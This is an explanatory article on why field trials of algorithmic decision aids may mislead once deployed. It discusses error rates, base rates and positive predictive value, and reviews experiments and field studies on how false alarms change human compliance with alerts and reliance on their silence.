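# Why field trials of algorithmic decision aids may not carry over to deployment, and how error rates change human reliance

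## What a field trial of a decision aid measures

An algorithmic decision aid is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a decision-maker, the person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such aids to warn doctors about patients who may be getting worse, courts use them to help judges estimate whether a defendant will offend before trial, and universities use them to help advisers identify students at risk of dropping out. In a randomised field trial, researchers randomly assign real cases to be decided with or without the aid, then compare the results.

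Suppose a clinic buys software to warn its doctors of early kidney injury. For the first year, the clinic shows doctors the alerts for a random half of its patients. Doctors catch more injuries in that half, so the clinic switches the alerts on for everyone. It also lowers the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert, because its managers want to miss fewer injuries. The software and the doctors are the same as before, but the doctors now get far more alerts, and a larger share of them are wrong. How the doctors react to this change determines whether the trial's result still holds.

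### Hits, misses and two kinds of error rate

An alert is a hit if the patient has the injury and a false alarm if not. Silence is a miss if the patient has the injury and a correct silence if not. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. If 100 in every 1,000 patients have the injury, the base rate is 10%.

| Per 1,000 patients with alerts switched on | Trial threshold | Lower threshold |
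|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70 | 90 |
| Misses | 30 | 10 |
| False alarms | 45 | 180 |
| Correct silences | 855 | 720 |
| False-positive rate | 45 of 900 = 5% | 180 of 900 = 20% |
| Correct-alert share | 70 of 115 = 61% | 90 of 270 = 33% |

The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the aid flags. The correct-alert share, which medical papers call the positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are right. Lowering the threshold adds 20 hits but also 135 false alarms. This trade-off is common. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found that language models looking for dangerous drug interactions often combined high sensitivity (few misses) with many false positives, which can leave more for human reviewers to check.

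During the trial year, alerts were turned on for 1,000 patients, and the doctors saw 115 alerts, 45 of them false. The following year, alerts were on for all 2,000 patients, and the doctors saw 540, 360 of them false. The number of false alarms rose eightfold because the false-positive rate quadrupled and the number of patients with alerts doubled.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. At the trial threshold the first is 5% and the second 39%. Both have the 45 false alarms on top of the fraction, but the first divides by all healthy patients and the second by all alerts. If *h* is the share of true cases that the aid catches, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

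correct-alert share = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The share of alerts that are wrong therefore depends on the base rate, even when the aid doesn't change. If the clinic's software were used at its trial threshold in a clinic where only 2% of patients have an injury, it would produce 14 hits and 49 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The false-positive rate would still be 5%, but 78% of the alerts would be wrong.

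Published papers define terms such as "false positive rate" in different ways. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* (Brownstein and Chen, 2021) uses "False Positive Rate" for the share of positive results that are wrong. For a test that catches 80% of past infections and wrongly flags 10% of uninfected people, it reports a false positive rate of 22.6% in a place where 30% of people have had the virus, 52.9% where 10% have, and about 93% where 1% have. By the usual definition, the share of uninfected people who test positive, the rate is 10% in all three places. Meteorologists have also confused "false alarm rate" with "false alarm ratio". The correction notice *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrected its authors' own error and surveyed other journal articles, finding that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently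 with the accepted definitions. It recommended stating how the figure is calculated. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a claim that an aid's false-positive rate "rose".

The difference also matters for behaviour, because a doctor notices how many alerts arrive and how often they are wrong, but not the 855 cases that correctly produce no alert. Her trust could therefore plausibly fall in the clinic with the 2% base rate, even though the false-positive rate there is the same.

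### From the aid to the patient

A drug acts on the person who takes it. An alert acts on a doctor, and researchers then measure what happens to the patient. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, draw this contrast and set the effect out as a chain:

aid's output → decision-maker → decision → outcome

If a trial finds no benefit, the aid's information may be useless, or the software may deliver useful information in a way that does not lead doctors to act on it.

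In a trial of kidney alerts, the alerts changed doctors' prescribing but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients at four hospitals who had acute kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that might harm the kidneys. For a random half, doctors saw an alert that prompted them to stop the drug. Within a day, doctors had stopped at least one such drug for 61.1% of the patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. The injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the patients with alerts and 25.3% of those without, a difference that chance could explain (relative risk 0.92, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.01).

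The alert's effect varied among the three kinds of drug. Doctors without an alert already stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers in 79% of patients, and the alert raised this only to 82%. For a class of blood-pressure drugs, it raised the figure from 62% to 71%, with no visible benefit to patients. For acid-suppressing drugs, it raised the figure from 17% to 22%, and bad outcomes fell from 31% to 27%. Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of that last benefit, with a wide margin of error. The benefit comes from one subgroup, and they acknowledge that it may be due to chance. If it is real, most of it probably came from other things doctors did after reading the alert. A trial that records only the recommended action can therefore miss much of the response. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, a single-centre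 trial, likewise found that alerts changed care without improving short-term kidney function.

Reliance is the general term for how far decisions follow the aid's output. It includes compliance, which means acting on an alert, and reliance on silence, which means carrying on as if nothing were wrong when no alert appears. The painkiller result shows why a third quantity is useful. Responsiveness is the probability that a decision-maker adopts a recommendation that differs from their own default decision. Where doctors would have stopped the drug anyway, following the alert changes nothing, so an aid can alter decisions only through responsiveness. The treatment under trial is therefore the software together with the way these particular people respond to it.

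### What randomisation secures

Because patients are assigned to get alerts at random, sicker patients do not collect in one group, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the alerts. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, call this internal validity: "Did in fact the experimental treatments make a difference in this specific experimental instance?" However, randomisation balances the groups on average over many trials, and a single small trial can still be unbalanced, a point *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* takes from the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

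Campbell and Stanley define external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect generalises to, and they think nobody can ever answer it completely. *Randomised trials in context* reports Cartwright's view that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but that claiming it will help people elsewhere requires further evidence.

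Much of the later work concentrates on populations. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, asks whether a result is relevant to a definable group of patients in a particular clinical setting. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, review statistical methods for applying an estimate from the people in a study to a target population. Those methods matter when a hospital uses another hospital's result, but they would do little for the invented clinic, whose trial patients were a random half of the population it later served. The clinic changed the treatment, the third item on Campbell and Stanley's list, with a new threshold and alerts on twice as many patients. Settings can matter too, even within one organisation. In the trial by Wilson and colleagues, the effect of the alerts on patients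 differed among the four hospitals by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03).

### When one patient's alert affects another patient's care

Statisticians define an effect using potential outcomes. For each patient, these are the decision the doctor would make with the alert and the decision the same doctor would make without it. Researchers can observe only one of the two for any patient, but randomisation lets them estimate the average difference across all patients, which is called the average treatment effect.

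This presupposes that "with the alert" picks out a single decision. Suppose the clinic had kept its threshold and changed only the number of patients with alerts switched on. For four patients, the potential decisions (does the doctor stop the drug?) might look like this:

| Patient | Alerts off for everyone | Alerts on for this patient and half the clinic | Alerts on for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
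| A | no | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| D | no | no | no |
| Share "yes" | 25% | 75% | 50% |

The doctor acts on Patient B's alert when alerts are fairly rare but ignores it when they are frequent. When the aid is shown on half of cases, its measured effect is 50 percentage points. The full-deployment effect, the difference between showing the aid on every case and showing it on none, is 25 points.

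The usual analysis rules out patient B by assuming no interference, meaning that the treatment of one case does not affect the decision on another. Under that assumption, the last two columns must be identical. No interference is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The other half is that the treatment comes in only one version. The clinic's rollout makes both doubtful, because it raised the doctors' exposure (the share of their past cases on which they saw the aid's output) and, with the lower threshold, introduced a version of the treatment that the trial did not include.

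Interference can affect the comparison group as well. A doctor who learns from alerts to stop a drug early may do the same for patients whose alerts are hidden, which shrinks the measured effect. Wilson and colleagues tested for this and found that the effect of their alerts did not weaken detectably with the length of time a hospital had used them (p = 0.51) or the number of alerts a doctor had already seen (p = 0.48). These results are evidence against a large spillover within the trial. They are weaker evidence about a full rollout, because such tests can detect only sizeable changes and because the researchers hid the alerts for half of the eligible patients throughout the trial.

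Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

### The claim that false positives change reliance

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) write in *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of student advising at Georgia State University, that randomised field trials may depend on features of the human response that could change outside the experiment. For example, a rise in an aid's false-positive rate "might influence how much human decisionmakers rely on it". They cite this idea from elsewhere and could not test it with their data, because they had no access to the risk scores that the advisers saw.

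In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) build a formal model in which a judge's responsiveness to predictions depends on the predictions the judge has already seen. Responsiveness falls as the judge sees more wrong predictions or, in a separate version, more "high risk" predictions, whether right or wrong. A rise in the false-positive rate would normally produce more of both. Raji and Liu based these rules on psychology and on research into how people use computers, then ran simulations on the records of a real trial with one judge. Because the simulated judges were programmed to follow the rules, the results indicate how far a trial could mislead if people behave this way, but not whether they do. Raji and Liu also point out that the first rule applies only if the judge learns that a prediction was wrong. A judge who detains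 a defendant on a false "high risk" score never finds out what the defendant would have done if free.

Suppose the clinic's doctors complied with 80% of alerts during the trial. Per 1,000 patients, they then acted on 56 of the 70 hits and on 36 false alarms. If compliance stays at 80% under the lower threshold, they act on 72 hits, which is the improvement the managers wanted, but they also make 144 needless interventions. If compliance drops to 50%, they act on 45 hits and 90 false alarms, so the more sensitive setting helps fewer patients than the old one and leads to more needless interventions. Compliance must stay above about 62% for doctors to act on more hits than they did in the trial.

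The first question is whether reliance responds to errors, and how strongly. If it does not, the managers can calculate the new effect from the error table and the trial's compliance figure. The second question is whether errors change after the trial. The clinic changed them on purpose, but a different mix of patients can change them even if the software stays the same. The third is whether the trial's own design alters reliance. Hiding the alerts for half of the patients halves the number of false alarms each doctor sees. If doctors react to that number, the trial will give a wrong estimate of the aid's effect in general use, even if its threshold and error rates do not change.

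## How people respond when an aid raises more false alarms

When the clinic lowers its threshold, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 61% to 33%. The absence of an alert becomes more reliable. It was correct for 855 of 885 patients (96.6%) at the trial threshold and is correct for 720 of 730 (98.6%) at the lower one. A doctor who knew these figures would have reason to treat alerts more sceptically and to worry less about patients without one.

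### Compliance, reliance on silence and a rational benchmark

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, separated compliance from reliance on silence (which human-factors papers call just "reliance") in the early 2000s. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler set out Meyer's benchmark for a rational user in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). The only property of the aid that should affect compliance is the share of its alerts that are correct. Reliance on silence should depend only on the share of silences that are correct, which medical papers call the negative predictive value. A rational user would therefore not trust silence less because of a false alarm, or alerts less because of a miss.

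How much compliance should fall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what else the doctor knows. Suppose a missed injury does nine times as much harm as a needless intervention. If an alert has probability *p* of being right, acting on it avoids an expected harm of 9*p* and causes an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so acting is better whenever *p* is above 10%. A doctor with no other information should then act on every alert at either threshold, so the extra false alarms should not change her behaviour.

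Most doctors have other evidence, such as blood tests and the patient's history. At the trial threshold, an alert meant odds of 70 to 45 that the patient had an injury. At the lower threshold the odds are 90 to 180, about a third as high. If the other evidence is independent of the software's errors, it now has to be about three times as strong to make the doctor equally confident. So a rational doctor may well act on fewer alerts after the change, mainly by ignoring those that no other evidence supports.

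### Cry wolf and probability matching

Early experiments on false alarms mostly studied what people do when a warning comes. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave them three successive warnings over three minutes, during which they could protect themselves. False alarms affected their fear and their protective behaviour. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, which suggested to Breznitz that the timing of the decision mattered.

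In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly three-quarters of alarms when three-quarters were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the article, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly altered response rates.

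Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and a person answers a random 75% of them, she makes the right choice 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. She would be right 75% of the time if she answered every alarm. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the minority who answered all or none had the better strategy, provided they answered all when most alarms were true and none when most were false. Matching also means that compliance falls steadily as false alarms increase, whereas under the simple benchmark it would not change until the share of true alarms crossed a cut-off.

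People may also respond late. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how the correct-alert share affects response time, and later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that people respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. Getty and colleagues also noted that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low correct-alert share, as the software did in the clinic with the 2% base rate.

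### An experiment that compared false alarms with misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley measured what people did when the aid was silent as well as after an alarm. The 32 participants, students at the University of Illinois, did two tasks at once and were told to give them equal priority. They used a joystick to control a drifting ball, and they watched a gauge and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range (a "system failure"). The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read.

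After 20 practice trials, the students did 80 test trials of 30 seconds each, half of which included a failure. One group of eight students had no aid. In the other three groups, a synthetic voice alerted students when the software detected a failure. The researchers told these students whether the aid was perfect and, if it was not, which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right. The researchers later dropped one student with unusually poor tracking from the miss-prone group.

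| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / misses | – | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 8 / 32 |
| False alarms / correct silences | – | 0 / 40 | 32 / 8 | 0 / 40 |
| Correct-alert share | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silences that are right | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
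| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 0.35 | – |
| Agreement with correct silences | – | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 0.05 |

The detection score d′ measures how well someone tells failures from normal trials, regardless of how readily they report failures in general. A score of zero means they are guessing. The two faulty aids were equally accurate, each right on 48 of the 80 trials, but one had a false-positive rate of 80% and the other had a rate of zero. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of how the type of error matters.

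The false-alarm-prone aid hurt performance on the gauge task more than the miss-prone aid did. Students who had it scored 2.04, below the 3.03 of students with no aid, even though it detected every failure. Students with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from the score with no aid. They caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed, because they kept watching the gauge themselves.

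With the false-alarm-prone aid, students still acted on 93% of true alarms, but they took four times as long to do so as students with the perfect aid. They acted on only 35% of false alarms. They were evidently checking the gauge before they pressed the key, so the false alarms mostly made them slower and less accurate and seldom led them to ignore a real failure. Their average compliance across all 72 alarms was about 67%, which doesn't show the gap between true and false alarms. For the clinic, a single compliance figure for both true and false alarms, such as the 80% used earlier, is therefore too crude if doctors can check an alert against other evidence.

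Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to measure reliance on silence. They recorded tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm, when a student who trusts the aid to signal failures can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so by Meyer's benchmark its users should have tracked as well as users of the perfect aid. Instead they had the largest mean error, 243, against 182 for the miss-prone aid. The report's text gives means of 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect aid but describes the perfect aid as possibly improving tracking, so the two labels look swapped. The false-alarm group did worst in either case, and it also did worse than the perfect-aid group on trials with no failure and no alarm (p < 0.01).

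The tracking data show that false alarms drew attention away from the tracking task while the aid was silent, but they are weaker evidence that students disbelieved the silence. When the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent for a whole trial, students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost the same as for the perfect aid, so they had not started to report failures that the aid had not announced. The alarm also sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so a few quiet seconds at the start usually meant only that it had not sounded yet, and a student might glance at the gauge to be ready for it. The difference in tracking between the two faulty aids could also be due to chance, so the claim that false alarms do more harm than misses rests on the gauge task.

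### Why false alarms spill over into silence

Dixon and colleagues offered three explanations for the loss of attention. First, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 alarms, against 40 for the perfect aid, and each one interrupted the joystick task. Second, false alarms are more noticeable and more annoying than misses, so people may come to think of the aid as generally unreliable without distinguishing between its errors. Third, students may have looked at the gauge in advance to decide faster when an alarm came, although their decisions were slower.

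Wiczorek and colleagues tested the idea that false alarms matter more than misses because they are more noticeable. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred pictures, half of which contained it. Before every aided picture, students saw either a red signal for "target" or a green signal for "no target", so the two answers were equally visible. After every picture, they learned whether they had been right. Two of the aids were correct in 90% of their green signals, but one was correct in 95% of its red signals and the other in only 75%. Because half the pictures contained the target, the first aid must have flagged about 5% of the target-free pictures and the second about 31%. Their hit rates were nearly the same, so the two aids differed mainly in their false-positive rates.

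Students with the better aid became less inclined to report a target when the signal was green. Students with the aid that raised more false alarms ignored the green signal, even though it was just as accurate. But in two other groups, whose red signals were right 90% of the time, lowering the share of correct green signals from 95% to 75% had no detectable effect on compliance with the red signals. The asymmetry therefore appeared even though both kinds of error were equally visible, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation based on visibility. People might still pay closer attention to errors that follow a warning.

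Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found support for a different account, that people fear missing something. In their version of the digit task, 72 students could spend 2 points to see the picture again before a decision worth 10 points either way. Half believed they were screening for cancer, and the others believed they were sorting two types of tissue. With an aid prone to false alarms, the "cancer" group often re-checked both alerts and silences, while the "tissue" group re-checked least of all. Even with an aid whose alerts and silences were equally accurate, students re-checked silences more. If people fear a miss, any loss of confidence in the aid may lead them to re-check the cases it didn't flag. The evidence for this is mixed, because the framing made little difference to users of the other two aids.

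Doctors at the clinic would be more like the "cancer" group than the "tissue" group. After the alert threshold falls, they could spend more time on patients without alerts, even though those patients are now less likely to have an injury. A trial that recorded only what doctors did after an alert would miss this extra time.

### When a lower threshold helped

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid had no advantage over the perfect one. Lowering the alert threshold of a real aid causes more false alarms but fewer misses, which can be a worthwhile trade. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied a cockpit display that warned of other aircraft on a collision course. Twelve student pilots used it at a neutral threshold, where it produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. Twelve others used it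 at a lower threshold, where it produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses. All of them also had to keep a cursor on target, a task that simulated the demands of flying.

Pilots with the lower threshold did better at both tasks. Their mean tracking error was 244.7, against 273.7 at the neutral threshold, and their detection score was 3.38, against 1.89. Meyer's benchmark predicts better tracking if pilots trusted the display's silence more once it missed fewer conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe suggested that detection improved because slower responses gave conflicts time to become clearer, but they acknowledged that much of the improvement remained unexplained.

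The article's abstract reports that compliance decreased as false alerts increased, but the detailed results are more mixed. Average response time did not change reliably. Pilots responded more slowly at the lower threshold only when tracking was easy or when the display used a three-level alert with a "maybe" category. With the ordinary two-level alert, pilots complied more with alerts and relied more on silence. The comparison is between two experiments with different pilots, who were not randomly assigned between them. Colcombe's dissertation, on the same kinds of alert, reported the opposite result for the second task, finding that aids with higher false alarm rates led to worse tracking and poorer working memory.

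People's response may depend on how far the share of correct alerts falls. In the cockpit experiments, that share fell only from 78% to 72% for the two-level alert. Wickens and Colcombe warned against assuming that the benefits would continue at much lower thresholds, where the share could drop below 50%. In the clinic, it falls to 33%.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers in the United States get an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft look likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, later looked for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers. The researchers examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts and judged 45% of the alerts to be false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

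Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody acted on. But the study found no evidence that these were true alerts, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Ignoring a false alert is the correct decision, so controllers who were doing their job well would be expected to leave more alerts unanswered at those centres. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

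The study was observational and covered only five facilities. Busy airspace might produce both more false alerts and more practised controllers, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. A small decline in responses to true alerts could also have gone undetected. But nearly half of the alerts were false, so if controllers had ignored alerts in proportion to how often they were false, as the students in Bliss and colleagues' study did, the effect would have been hard to miss.

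The controllers' main advantage was probably that they had information of their own, because they watch the aircraft continuously on radar. Wickens and colleagues found that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai described the same pattern in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most alerts drew no response, and controllers who did act had usually done so before the alert. A false alert then adds noise to a judgement the controller has already made. Where conflicts were harder to picture from the radar, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts. A doctor who suspects kidney injury only because the software has flagged it has less independent information for judging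 the alert than a controller watching the radar.

People also get different feedback in different settings. The students in the laboratory learned the truth within seconds of every decision, which made it easy to learn that an aid was unreliable. After a false alarm, controllers can usually watch the two aircraft pass safely, but a doctor who stops a drug after an alert may never learn whether the patient's kidneys were in danger. She could keep trusting a poor aid, or decide it is poor based on a few memorable cases.

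Dixon and colleagues' students also had trouble checking the alarms, because the gauge was hard to read and each look at it hurt their performance on the joystick task. When checking is that disruptive, people facing many false alarms have to either waste effort or guess. By contrast, a controller can check an alert by glancing at a screen she is already watching. Expertise and workload probably matter too, since the students had 20 practice trials and two competing tasks, while controllers are trained for their job and work under staffing rules. We cannot tell from the field study which of these differences matter, because its controllers differed from the students in all of these ways at once.

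Estimates of how many alerts are useless also depend on the definition. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at high-altitude control centres were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so the figure may include accurate warnings about problems a controller had already solved. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports a far worse case in the upper airspace of West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. People may respond differently when 99% of alerts are false, even though no cry-wolf effect appeared when 28% to 58% were.

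### Trust after errors

In much of the recent work, the aid gives an answer on every case, so its errors are hard to classify as false alarms or misses. Researchers instead study how far people follow advice in general. One well-known pattern is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. The opposite failing is automation bias, in which people follow the aid even when their own judgement would have been better.

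Laboratory studies often find that people give an aid too little weight. In the digit task, Wiczorek and colleagues' students would have scored higher by copying the signal every time. Those with the more accurate aids reached a detection score of 2.39 in their last block, compared with 3.03 for the signal alone. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a similar task and varied both the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task. Performance with the aid always fell short of the best possible, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable or the task was hardest. People did not increase their reliance as much as the aid's quality justified. If developers improve the software after a trial to fix a false-alarm problem, decision-makers may therefore benefit from only part of the improvement.

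Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked trust from one case to the next. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each one, participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers counted how often people switched when their first answer differed from the assistant's, which is close to a direct measurement of responsiveness.

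Trust and switching rose together, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 across the three versions of the study. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors were therefore less likely to follow both bad and good advice when they trusted the assistant less. These figures do not show that a particular error caused a particular drop in responsiveness, because they compare moments of high and low trust across different people, and naturally sceptical people will account for many of the low-trust moments.

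Srinivasan and Thomason also ran experiments that varied what the assistant displayed. Adding an explanation supporting its answer when trust was low reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%. Showing explanations all the time helped less and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Reliance therefore depends on the display as well as on the error rates, so a hospital that redesigns its alert screen after a trial has also changed the treatment that was tested.

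### What radiologists report

Laboratory participants use an aid for an hour or so, but Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had used one in routine work. The software marks possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans, which the radiologists read remotely for a national network. Only 12 of the 65 agreed that false positives were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Twenty said frequent false positives made them second-guess their own decisions.

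Thirty-three of the 65 radiologists trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it disagreed. This does not necessarily mean that responsiveness is near zero, because a radiologist who does not trust a conflicting alert may still look at the scan again and find a bleed. Twenty-three thought the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Four admitted to examining a scan less thoroughly after a negative result. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution against treating this as the true rate of reduced vigilance, since radiologists may be unaware of it or reluctant to admit it.

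The survey recorded radiologists' perceptions, not their behavior. It has no comparison with a setting where the software raised fewer false alarms, and the radiologists who answered may have been the most annoyed. It is good evidence that false alarms are a burden in ordinary practice, but it can't show how many true alerts radiologists dismissed as a result.

### Direction, size and speed

The experiments mostly agree that people act on alerts more slowly or less often when a smaller share of alerts is correct. More false alarms can also make people check silent cases more, contrary to what a rational user would do, particularly when they think a miss would be serious. Fewer misses can counteract these effects, so lowering the alert threshold can improve overall performance if the share of correct alerts stays fairly high. Controllers who had good information of their own did not detectably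 neglect true alerts.

The size of the effect is much less certain, as the clinic example shows. If its doctors behave like most of Bliss and colleagues' students, they will act on about the same share of alerts as are correct, without telling true alerts from false ones. Per 1,000 patients, they would then act on 43 of 70 true alerts at the trial threshold and only 30 of 90 at the lower one. If they instead check alerts as Dixon and colleagues' students did, acting on 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones, they would act on 84 true alerts and 63 false ones at the lower threshold. The same software change could therefore lower the number of injuries that doctors treat or raise it considerably, depending on whether they can check an alert and have time to do so, which laboratory percentages cannot establish for a particular clinic.

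People respond quickly when feedback is immediate. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, the difference in reliance on silence appeared in the first block of 100 aided pictures and did not change reliably in the second. Wiczorek and Meyer found no change in re-checking between two blocks of 80. Dixon and colleagues told students in advance which errors to expect, so their results are weak evidence of how fast people learn. In a hospital, a doctor may see a few alerts a week and find out only later, if at all, which were false. The kidney-alert trial by Wilson and colleagues found no detectable weakening as doctors saw more alerts, but the trial did not deliberately change its error rates. How long doctors take to adjust to a sudden rise in false alarms is largely unmeasured.

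## Working out how error rates will differ in deployment

People's response to alerts depends partly on how often the alerts are right, so anyone applying a trial's result to general use needs to know what errors the aid will make in general use. A hospital can work out much of this before rollout.

Suppose a hospital tests an aid on a ward where 10% of patients have the condition it looks for. The aid flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and 5% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). The hospital then considers either using the aid at the same threshold in a clinic where only 2% of patients have the condition, or keeping it on the ward and lowering the threshold.

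| Per 1,000 cases | Trial | Lower base rate | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Hits | 80 | 16 | 90 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 | 180 |
| All alerts | 125 | 65 | 270 |
| Correct-alert share | 64% | 25% | 33% |

In the clinic, false alarms per 1,000 patients barely change, but hits fall sharply. To find 80 true cases, staff would have to deal with 245 false alarms instead of 45. A manager would miss this increase in false alarms per true case by tracking only the false-positive rate, which stays the same, or only the number of alerts, which falls by half.

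The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds that an alert is right = (sensitivity / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate)).

In the trial, the aid's ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate is 80/5 = 16, and the setting's ratio of cases to non-cases is 1/9. Multiplying them gives odds of 1.8 to 1 that an alert is correct, or 64%. In the clinic, the ratio of cases to non-cases drops to 1/49, so the aid would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% at the same sensitivity to keep 64% of its alerts correct.

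### Checking that two reports count the same thing

Some apparent changes in error rates come from the way researchers count. In 2018, for example, the American hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a score threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These counts imply that it flagged about 17% of the hospitalisations without sepsis (its false-positive rate) and that 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis.

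The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted, when even an accurate alert would be too late to help.

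The definition of sepsis still matters for version 2 of the model, which Epic released in 2022. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing staff the scores. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the base rate was 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%, and the share of alerts that were correct was 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8%, respectively.

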